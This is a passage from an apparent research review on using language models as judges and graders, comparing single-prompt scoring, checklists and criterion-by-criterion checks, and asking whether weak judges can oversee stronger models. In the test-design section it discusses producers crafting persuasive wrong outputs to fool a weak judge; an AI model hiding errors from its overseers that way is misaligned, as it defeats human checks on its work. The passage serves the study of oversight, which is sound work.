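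A gap can also narrow because the strong judge gets worse, which helps nobody. A more useful measure is the share of the gap that the weak judge makes up:

R = (W_split − W_whole) / (S_best − W_whole)

W is the weak judge's accuracy with each method, and S_best is the strong judge's accuracy with whichever method works better for it. If R is 1, splitting makes the weak judge as accurate as the strong one. If R is negative, splitting makes the weak judge less accurate. The formula also works with error rates in place of accuracies.

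### RAND's five methods and five judges

At RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five judges: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The material was 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 expert-graded answers and 70 logs of AI agents at work. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a fraction of the scale. The researchers compared five methods:

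- Single prompt: the judge reads the whole rubric in one call and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the lowest error on synthetic examples.
- List of items: the judge checks each item on an existing list in a separate call, and a program adds up the yes/no verdicts.
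- Criteria decomposition: a model turns a general rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm fits their weights to synthetic examples.

The single prompt did best overall. With rewritten rubrics, the judges' errors on replies to harmful requests rose from 0.098–0.146 to 0.436–0.524. Prompt optimization did worse than the single prompt in 19 of 20 combinations of judge and material.

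Only the last two methods split the judgment. The list of items takes its checks from the experts' rubric, while criteria decomposition has a model generate them. RAND used lists for the answers and the agent logs, and criteria decomposition trees for the essays and the replies. Each cell below gives the error with the single prompt, then with the split method.

| Judge | Expert-graded answers (list) | Agent logs (list) | Essays (tree) | Replies to harmful requests (tree) |
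|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 |
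| Gap between best and worst judge | 0.143 → 0.019 | 0.067 → 0.055 | 0.017 → 0.044 | 0.048 → 0.191 |

In the first column, the list helped weaker judges more, as supporters of small checks predict. With the list, Claude 3.5 Haiku closed 76% of its gap to GPT-4.1, and the two mini models closed about half of theirs. The two strongest judges did slightly worse with it. GPT-4.1 with the single prompt was still the better choice for anyone who could afford it, because its error of 0.120 was lower than any judge's with the list.

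With only 48 answers, these figures are uncertain. Haiku's 95% confidence intervals are 0.207 to 0.323 with the single prompt and 0.109 to 0.208 with the list. They just overlap, which can happen even when the difference is real. If the two estimates are independent, Haiku's improvement is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. For each of the other four judges, the change is less than one standard error. The intervals for GPT-4o mini (0.125 to 0.238 and 0.100 to 0.209) and GPT-4.1 (0.086 to 0.163 and 0.096 to 0.201), for example, overlap much more than Haiku's. The evidence that lists help weaker judges more therefore comes mostly from one model.

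Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. The lists had between 1 and 22 items, and a judge using the single prompt also had to work out the total. Haiku may have been able to check the items but not add up the points. Having the judge check all the items in one prompt and a program add up the verdicts would have tested this, but none of the five methods did this. Comparing the judges with the experts' scores may also have favoured checking items separately, since the rubric gave one point per item and the experts' scores were also totals of these points.

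On the agent logs, every judge had lower error with the single prompt than with splitting, though the two intervals for each judge overlap. Splitting raised error least for the two judges that had done worst with the single prompt, so the gap between weaker and stronger judges shrank slightly.

The lists narrowed the gap on the answers, but the trees widened it on both essays and replies, and Haiku's error on the replies nearly tripled. But these results are a poor test of splitting in general. The human score for each essay was a single overall mark, which favours a judge that also gives one. The weights came from synthetic examples that one model wrote and another checked. GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on 85 synthetic essays, but 0.142 on real essays, where RAND later used a tree of the same shape. For the replies, a weighted sum may be the wrong rule, because a refusal should score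 zero however well it does on other criteria.

All five judges are now old, four came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the 48 answers. Haiku was the weakest judge on those answers, but even it was probably more capable than Mistral-7B, whereas the weak judges that matter for oversight are less capable than the models they grade.

### Checklists written by a stronger model

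*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains for small judges. GPT-4o wrote five to ten yes/no questions for each user query. A small judge answered each question in a separate call, and a response's score was the average probability the judge gave to "yes". The researchers used these scores to choose between pairs of responses, then compared the choices with people's, which included ties. Random guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. Two people agreed 64.7% of the time, and GPT-4o without a checklist matched people 66.6% of the time.

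They also tried a fixed checklist of six general questions about qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The average agreement with people for each size of judge was as follows.

| Judges | One score after written analysis | Six fixed questions | GPT-4o's questions for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters | 31.0% | 41.2% | 52.4% |
| Seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters | 54.2% | 45.2% | 60.2% |

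With GPT-4o's questions, both groups improved, and the gap between them fell from 23 points to 8. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 31.1% to 60.7%, closing 83% of its gap to GPT-4o. However, Llama-3.2-1B gained only one point, so a checklist does not help every small judge much.

The fixed questions contain no information about the particular query, so they show the effect of splitting alone. They helped the smallest judges but lowered agreement for six of the seven larger ones. Even the smallest judges may have gained mostly from fewer ties rather than easier checks, since an average of six probabilities rarely produces a tie. A judge that gives almost every answer the same mark out of ten produces a tie almost every time, which probably explains why several small judges did worse than random guessing.

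GPT-4o's questions, by contrast, could contain the answer. For a query about the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025", so the judge no longer has to work out the date. Wei and colleagues describe the questions as "a distillation of knowledge from powerful LLMs".

Another of their experiments shows how much a small judge can gain from another model's analysis without any splitting. They gave judges GPT-4o's written analysis of a response and asked only for a score. Qwen2-1.5B's agreement with GPT-4o rose from 36.4% to 70.3%, close to the 74.0% that the much larger Qwen2-72B reached with the same help. Most of the difference between the two judges had been in their own analyses.

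This is a sensible way to save money. Wei and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 models on a benchmark of 1,024 queries would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o and $71 with Llama-3-8B, including the cost of writing the checklists. But it moves the difficult work to whoever writes the checklist. *RubricBench* (2026) gave the same judges no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves or a human-written one. The judges did worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones, and extra computation did not remove the difference. Criteria will therefore probably help a weak judge less if it has to write them itself.

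### When the judge still gives one verdict

Other experiments gave small judges a checklist or rubric but let them decide the overall verdict. These experiments test whether weak judges can use criteria, which is necessary for separate checks to help them.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six different styles. The judges answered every item and then chose the better of two responses or scored one response from 1 to 5. Without a checklist, they explained their reasoning before giving the verdict. The researchers also tested using the checklist only when a judge's ten repeated verdicts disagreed.

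In the pairwise test, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist style. The four smallest judges accounted for 11 of these and the four largest for 9, so there is little sign that small judges benefited more. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, showed a difference with all six styles, while Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B showed none.

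Using checklists more widely improved the small judges' pairwise accuracy only slightly. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that judges may already consider checklist items without being given them. In the scoring test, using checklists selectively made no significant difference for any judge. However, the human scores used as the standard in that test were noisy, with raters' scores correlating at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

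A checklist can also mislead a small judge. One task was to name the programming language of a line of code. The checklist covered whether the response recognized the `printf` function and the syntax as typical of C, although the user had asked only for the language's name. With this checklist, Qwen2.5-7B's score moved further from the human score.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with step-by-step thinking, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Three small Qwen3 models judged which reply was better in pairs from RewardBench. The first three columns of results show accuracy averaged over four categories of task, and the last two show accuracy on safety alone.

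| Judge | No help | Rubric | Thinking | Safety, no help | Safety, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% | 52.9% | 62.0% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 71.2% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 84.2% | 95.3% |

The rubric helped the strongest of the three judges most, by 4.9 points on average, and the weakest least, by 0.9. The clearest gains were on safety, where a good verdict depends on applying a policy. The two larger judges did better on safety with a rubric than with thinking, but the smallest did worse than chance with or without a rubric. Thinking raised each judge's average by about ten points, so it didn't narrow the gap between them either.

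Jayarao and colleagues put the rubric in one prompt and asked for one verdict, so their experiment does not test splitting. It does suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability before criteria can help it. Thinking may involve some splitting, since the judge can consider one point at a time, but nothing forces it to.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested how well judges find errors in the work of AI research agents. Across models, judges found errors more accurately when they examined one step or passage at a time than when they examined a whole log or report. Rubric scoring was most useful when the judge was strong enough to apply it reliably. To apply a rubric to a long log, the judge had to find evidence across many steps and distinguish several kinds of error, which could confuse a weaker judge. Weaker judges may therefore benefit from having less to read at once, even when more criteria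 do not help them.

### Small judges and judges that lack knowledge

Suppose a model translates a long contract from Finnish into English. One judge reads Finnish but loses track in long documents, and another reads no Finnish. Checking one clause at a time could help the first judge a great deal, but the second still couldn't check the translation.

A Finnish lawyer could help the second judge by writing criteria such as "clause 4 says that the tenant pays for heating". The judge could then check the English text without knowing Finnish. But this depends on the lawyer's knowledge, and someone has to trust the lawyer. If the only available expert is the model that wrote the translation, the judge still can't check the translation without trusting that model.

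The gains in RAND's list experiment and in *RocketEval* fit the first case or the lawyer's help. RAND's judges were probably more capable than whoever wrote the answers, and they seem to have struggled with handling many items at once. In *RocketEval*, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters may well have been weaker than the best models it graded, but GPT-4o had written its questions. Neither experiment shows that splitting helps a judge that lacks the producer's knowledge and has no help from a stronger model.

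Xie and colleagues come closer to testing such a judge. Half of the 3,000 science answers in their dataset came from Qwen3-4B, and the other half were reference answers. Judges from the same model family, some smaller than Qwen3-4B, checked one criterion at a time. The study scored the judges by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Written verdicts | Verdicts read from internal states |
|---|---|---|
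| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.864 |

When judges checked each criterion in isolation, the smaller judges' written verdicts scored well below those of the largest. The researchers' classifier narrowed the gap from 0.196 to 0.071, but it had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on other answers. GPT-4o also supplied the labels treated as correct, so the scores measure how closely the small judges match GPT-4o. The scores cover both the reference answers and Qwen3-4B's. The experiment cannot show whether splitting helped the judges, because they never assessed whole outputs.

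Evidence that weak and strong judges agree once they have a rubric is weaker still. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared six judges of different capability and concluded that "without it, grading turns back into answering, and capability matters again". It measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between answers explain nearly all the variation in scores. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 on questions with a rubric and 0.466 on those without. But the judges' scores differed no more on the questions without a rubric than on some questions with one. Without a rubric, the judges gave all the answers to each question nearly the same mark, which left little variation for the correlation to measure.

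Judges can still score differently when they use the same rubric. In training runs described in *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model scored the same outputs against explicit rubric items. The researchers excluded about a quarter of 25,600 outputs because the judges disagreed. GPT-4o mini had given the higher score in 99.6% of those cases, and it accepted incomplete explanations more readily. Capability also matters within a single check, as the smaller graders' errors in Rule-Based Rewards showed. In *RubricEval* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge reached a balanced accuracy of only about 65% on easy criteria, compared with about 90% for much larger judges.

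### How to test a judge that knows less than the producer

A direct test needs tasks where the researchers know the correct answer, the producer is sometimes right, and the judge cannot find the answer alone. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with hidden tests would both work. The researchers would first have the judge attempt each task many times and discard any it could solve, because it could grade those by comparing the output with its own solution.

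The judge would then assess each remaining output twice, once as a whole and once by checking each criterion in isolation, and would see the same criteria both times. A judge as capable as the producer would do the same, and comparing the two judges would show the gap that splitting is supposed to close. The most important thing to vary is who writes the criteria.

| Author of the criteria | What a gain from splitting would show |
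|---|---|
| The weak judge | Splitting helps even without outside knowledge |
| An expert who knows the field but not the answer | General expertise can guide a weak judge through new work |
| Someone who has the correct answer | A weak judge can apply knowledge that someone else has supplied |

*RocketEval* resembles the last row, because a strong model could put the answer into the criteria. The expert who does not know the answer is the most realistic case for oversight. A mathematician who cannot find a proof may still know what a sound proof in the field has to establish, and could write criteria from that knowledge.

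Some of the wrong outputs should be deliberately persuasive, as in Ought's film-review experiment, where experts argued for both true and false claims. A small judge may catch careless mistakes but still accept an error that the producer has tried to hide. The researchers should also report how often the judge accepts wrong outputs, since average accuracy could rise while the judge became easier to fool.

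Testing whether splitting helps weaker judges more would take more outputs than measuring its effect on a single judge, because the test compares two such effects. Under the assumptions that gave about 1,050 outputs for one judge, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two judges' gains would take about 2,100 outputs, if chance variation in the two gains is independent.

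## How accurately judges check a single criterion

Rubric checking works only if judges usually get single criteria right. In tests published in 2026, their accuracy ranges from about 95% to little better than guessing.

### Research reports and coding logs

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-written criteria, each paired with an output. Of the criteria, 1,615 are for AI-written research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 843 are for logs from AI coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every pair separately, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. These checks are not quick for people. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion.

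Eighteen models judged each criterion in isolation. On the reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On the logs, the best judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. The human figures average the two groups' scores against the final labels, and they are probably a little too high because the groups' own answers helped determine those labels. On the logs, the two groups scored 94.8% and 86.2%.

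Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 88.1% on the reports, 3.3 points below GPT-5.4. On the logs it scored 71.6%, 17.8 points below GPT-5.4. The result on reports is good evidence that a weak judge can check criteria, because many of the reports came from systems that are presumably more capable than Qwen3.5-9B, such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Gemini 3 Pro. But people had supplied the criteria, and the judge only had to decide whether the report covered them. It had the same help on the logs and still did much worse. Length may be only part of the reason, since a judge also has to follow the order of a log's tool calls, failed attempts and repairs.

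The researchers sorted the criteria into four categories for each kind of output. The table gives balanced accuracy in each.

| Category | What the criteria concern | Highest score | Median judge | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | Structure and presentation | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Reports: numbers | Dates, counts and other figures | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| Reports: logic | Reasoning and conditions | 96% | 87% | 84% |
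| Reports: facts | Factual claims and evidence | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| Logs: task | Requested behaviour and code changes | 87% | 81% | 72% |
| Logs: planning | Progress and to-do lists | 93% | 81% | 74% |
| Logs: tools | Correct use of tools and their results | 90% | 76% | 74% |
| Logs: rules | Safety, system and project rules | 89% | 76% | 67% |

A judge can often settle a formatting criterion by looking at one table or heading, but a rule that the agent must read a file before editing it applies to every edit in the log.

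These scores come from unusually clean criteria. Before labelling, the researchers removed criteria that asked for subjective preferences, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. For example, they removed a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" unless the task fixed a date or source. They rejected about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Ordinary rubrics still contain such criteria, so judges are probably somewhat less accurate on those rubrics.

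### How judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues give an example adapted from a real case. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secrets from a certain file and not to mention this rule to the user. When the user asked for a secret key from the file, the assistant refused, citing a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the correct answer was no because the refusal revealed the rule. In effect, the judge had assessed whether the assistant was right to refuse instead of whether it had disclosed its instructions.

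The researchers read through the strongest judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because it claimed to cover those years, but missed older evidence in the text. Other judges added their own requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a software filter because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

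Judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on logs and too lenient on reports. Changing the prompt did not reliably fix this. When the researchers told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on logs rose by 11.8 points, but Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2.

### Repeated votes and several criteria per call

A cheap way to reduce errors is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right about a criterion with probability p each time, and its answers are independent, the majority of k votes (k odd) is right with probability

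P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes from k. With p = 0.8, five votes raise accuracy to 94%. With p = 0.3, they lower it to 16%.

Peng and colleagues had each of six judges vote repeatedly on the criteria in a fifth of the benchmark. Voting raised scores by at most 1.2 points on the reports and 4.5 on the logs, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on the logs with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting made errors on those criteria more likely. Some judges have little random error for voting to remove. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

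The researchers also put several criteria in one call. On the reports, using four criteria per call changed the judges' scores by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On the logs, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 20 points. These losses were large and consistent, but their exact sizes are unreliable because this part of the test probably included only about 30 unmet criteria from the logs, and each one counts heavily in balanced accuracy. The judges may have done worse because they had to make several decisions about one very long log, or because the criteria interfered with each other.

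### Criteria that judges dispute

*RubricEval* covers 3,486 criteria for whether chatbots followed instructions. Models supplied most of the labels, in three steps:

1. Four judge models checked each rubric jointly. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models checked the remaining criteria in isolation. If they now agreed, the criterion joined the easy set, with their verdict as its label. This set has 2,034 criteria.
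3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' explanations for the rest. If both reached the same verdict, the criterion joined the hard set, which has 1,452. Otherwise the researchers dropped it.

People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160. On a separate set of disputed criteria, the two reasoning models' method matched the human labels 85.4% of the time. A perfect judge might therefore score only about 85% on the hard set.

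| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

The figures are balanced accuracies. o3 ranked first, but this is weak evidence that it is the best judge because it helped set the labels. The low scores on the hard set are also weak evidence about ordinary rubrics, because that set contains only criteria that judges had already disagreed about. *RubricEval* removed the clearest criteria and RuVerBench removed the least clear ones, so accuracy on a typical rubric is probably between the accuracies they report.

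Averaged over four judges, accuracy was highest for criteria about consistency across a conversation (82%) and the order of items (81%). It was lowest for criteria about completing the task (75%), staying in a role (76%), general quality (76%) and keeping to the topic (77%), some of which nearly restate the original task. Accuracy varied more between judges than between types of criteria. GPT-4o was right on 71% of all criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 86%. The 81% average for order includes 61% for GPT-4o and 95% for GPT-OSS-120B.

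Judges were much more accurate when they checked criteria in isolation than when they checked them jointly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% in isolation and 70.4% jointly, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. But the test set favours isolated checking, because the researchers kept only criteria on which joint checking had produced disagreement and took the labels in the easy set from isolated checks. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in both modes, and that gain is harder to attribute to the selection of criteria.

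### Paying for a better judge

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether spending more removes errors. They had three cheap models judge 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven human-labeled benchmarks. The judges matched only 50% to 57% of the labels overall because most criteria required a rating on a scale. The researchers then asked for more reasoning, switched to a more expensive model from the same company, or had the judges check criteria jointly instead of in isolation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Figures in brackets exclude one set of essays by learners of English.

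| Change | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 0.0 (−0.1) | +0.5 (−0.4) | −0.4 (+0.4) |
| More expensive model | +2.1 (+0.5) | −1.8 (−1.6) | +3.4 (+1.5) |
| Joint checking | +1.5 (−0.5) | +1.4 (−0.7) | +0.3 (+1.2) |

Having the judges reason more made almost no difference, although they had already reasoned somewhat in the first test. The more expensive models cost three to eight times as much at list prices but were little more accurate outside the essays. Two of them were older than the cheap models they replaced, so this comparison is about price and is only weak evidence on whether newer models will make fewer mistakes.

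Joint checking cut the cost by 19% to 45%. Of 27 comparisons between a judge's joint and isolated checks on one set of outputs, only four differed significantly, with joint checking producing two gains on the essays and two losses elsewhere. The outputs were far shorter than coding logs, which may explain why joint checking did so little harm. Although the averages were similar, joint checking changed 12% to 24% of the verdicts. Repeating some of the joint requests changed 7% to 14%.

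### Whether judges share their mistakes

A second judge can catch the first judge's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which give probabilities for the permitted answers without writing an explanation. On 84 of the most confident errors made by one of these models, Jev, the three cheap language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The more expensive models did so in 95%. The cheap models also repeated 87% of the most confident errors made by the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 48%. Taking the middle verdict of three judges never clearly beat the best single judge.

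Some of these may not be true errors. In 62 of the 72 cases where several people had rated the output, the raters disagreed. On the English essays, people gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the cheap models each did so at most 4.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the errors. It also does not fit the Decider, which rated the essays about as accurately as people did.

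The three leading judges on RuVerBench also appear to have shared more mistakes than chance would produce. Peng and colleagues describe the overlap between the judges' errors as surprisingly low, at 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the logs. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors at roughly these judges' rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. A second judge should still help more on RuVerBench than on the scales, because most of the RuVerBench errors were not shared by both judges.

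### The same ranking from different verdicts

In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check reports by three research systems against 931 criteria. The scores are the weighted share of criteria met.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

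Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, and Gemini 3 Flash cost about a fifth or a sixth as much as the other judge. But they agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts (kappa 0.53). Gemini 3 Flash scored every system higher, by 4 to 15 points, so with a pass mark of 0.7, two systems would pass under Gemini 3 Flash and none under the other judge. Without human labels for these criteria, the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate.

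The order of the top two systems is also uncertain. The gap between them was statistically significant only with Claude as judge, and an earlier evaluation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had put OpenAI's system narrowly first. The two judges disagreed on about 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth.

### What makes a check easy

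A check is easy when the evidence is short and in one place, and the criterion states exactly what counts as meeting it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that updates someone's savings report. A judge can check that the stored savings goal is $20,000 by reading one value. To check that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data, it has to compare figures in two places, $1,147 and $1,832.48. To check that the assistant consulted a bank account before reporting the total, it has to find two events in a log of 51 and compare their order.

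Five judging systems, all using the same model, judged 2,586 human-labelled criteria for assistants. Each system's score is its F1 for finding unmet criteria. A judge that called every criterion unmet would score about 0.46.

| What the judging system could examine | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the assistant's reply | 0.65 |
| The files and data the assistant left behind (two systems) | 0.92 each |
| Those files and the log, with the researchers' own system, Sauron | 0.96 |
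| Those files and the log, with an older system | 0.52 |

A judge that cannot see the evidence does badly even when the criterion is simple. The older system's score suggests that a judge with access to the evidence can still do badly if it looks in the wrong places.

Many checks in professional rubrics require more than finding one value. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* sorted 2,464 investment-banking criteria by the main work they required. Only 16% required the judge to confirm a fixed value. Another 21% required recalculating a figure from its inputs, and 9% required tracing a value between two places. About 5% depended on accounting conventions, which the criterion may not state.

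Having little text to check does not help much if the standard is unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash check chemistry students' answers, which averaged about 120 words, against yes/no criteria. It matched the teaching assistants' verdicts 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In earlier work, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 86.8% after training on graded answers. Gemini was surely better at chemistry, so RoBERTa's advantage probably came from learning how strictly the teaching assistants applied each criterion.

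*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared clear and unclear standards by having the same models and people judge the same answers. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria.

People and models also tend to disagree among themselves about the same criteria. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experts and three models checked 4,052 pairs, each made up of a financial report and a criterion. The experts disagreed among themselves on 17% of the pairs where the models were unanimous, and on 60% of those where the models split. Rubric writers could therefore look for unclear criteria by testing each one on several models, and rewrite those the models disagree on. Unanimous models can still be wrong, but where both groups were unanimous, their verdicts differed on only 38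 of 2,867 pairs.

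## Criteria that are as hard to check as the original task

A judge can understand a criterion and have all the evidence, but still be unable to check it. For example, to check "The proof is valid", a judge has to grade the whole proof. A rubric can therefore look like a list of small checks even when one of them takes nearly all the work.

### Four sources of difficulty

Some criteria, such as "the proof is correct", restate the overall question. Replacing that criterion with "each step follows from the earlier ones" gives the judge many short checks. In a Lean proof each check would be mechanical, but in an ordinary written proof one step can be as hard to check as the whole proof. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a wrong solution about trees, which are networks of points and lines without loops. The solution claims that any tree comes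 from a smaller one by adding a point "in one of two ways". Both ways give the new point one or two neighbours, but the point at the centre of a star-shaped tree can have many more. A judge who thinks of the star will see the mistake at once. Otherwise the claim looks plausible, and splitting it into smaller claims won't help the judge think of the star.

Other criteria require knowledge that the judge lacks. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and one criterion is that the painkiller must be safe with the patient's other medicines. The judge could check one pair of medicines at a time, but would still need to know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding, unless a pharmacist had supplied a table of interactions.

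A criterion can also require a search for violations, such as the rule that a case report must never name the patient. Several judges could divide the pages of a report among themselves, but some searches are too large for that. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so nobody can check that it is always right by trying every input, even though each one is easy to check.

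Finally, some criteria require a prediction. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to protect sugar cane from beetles. The toads did little to stop the beetles and poisoned native predators. A judge of the plan could have asked separately whether the toads would survive, eat the beetles, or harm other animals. Answering each question would still have required a forecast, and the list would have helped only if its author had thought of the harm that actually occurred.

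### Letting someone else solve the task first

A judge given a reference answer only has to check whether a response matches it, rather than work out the answer itself. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge with the correct answer in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer, and on 99.3% of answers to questions with several.

Reference materials also help people check answers. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents, so they did not need specialized legal training. Their ratings agreed closely (kappa 0.88). A model judge matched the human ratings 88.3% of the time. It was stricter than the human raters, rejecting 15% of the answers they accepted and accepting only 3% of those they rejected.

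In both cases someone had already done the difficult part. This may even have increased the total work, but graders can reuse one expert's solution for thousands of outputs, so doing the difficult part in advance is often worthwhile.

Errors in the reference also lead to errors in the judge's decisions. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference, but when the reference is all they have, they mark down correct answers that it omits. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of failures caused by judges' own knowledge, says that an ideal judge should follow the reference. That rule makes sense only if the reference is more reliable than both the judge and the model that produced the output.

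### When the reference answer is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers where possible, so that grading required little more than comparing numbers.

The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. The check was very easy, but it gave wrong results because it relied on the experts' solutions, which were difficult to get right.

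As models improve, a disagreement between a model and the reference answer is more likely to mean that the reference is wrong. Suppose experts' reference answers are wrong 5% of the time, a model is wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. If the two never make the same mistake, they disagree on 6.9% of problems, and in 71% of those cases only the reference is wrong. A judge that always sided with the reference would mark the model wrong on 6.9% of problems, more than three times its true error rate.

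Rechecking disagreements corrects many such errors, but not those where the expert and the model reach the same wrong number. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but it could happen if both make the same mistake, and some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The problem's author presumably started from the equation, so writing the problem was much easier than solving it. None of the five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested found the answer. The author of a problem like this can supply a reliable reference answer without being better than the model at solving it. Most tasks that people want AI to do, such as designing a drug, don't come with an answer that someone chose in advance.

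### Grading mathematical proofs

Competition proofs are a good test of how much a judge depends on such help, because the problems come with solutions and experts can agree fairly well on grades. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models graded the same proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme that listed what earned or lost points, or with both. The table shows how often each model's grade was within one point of the experts' grade.

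| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
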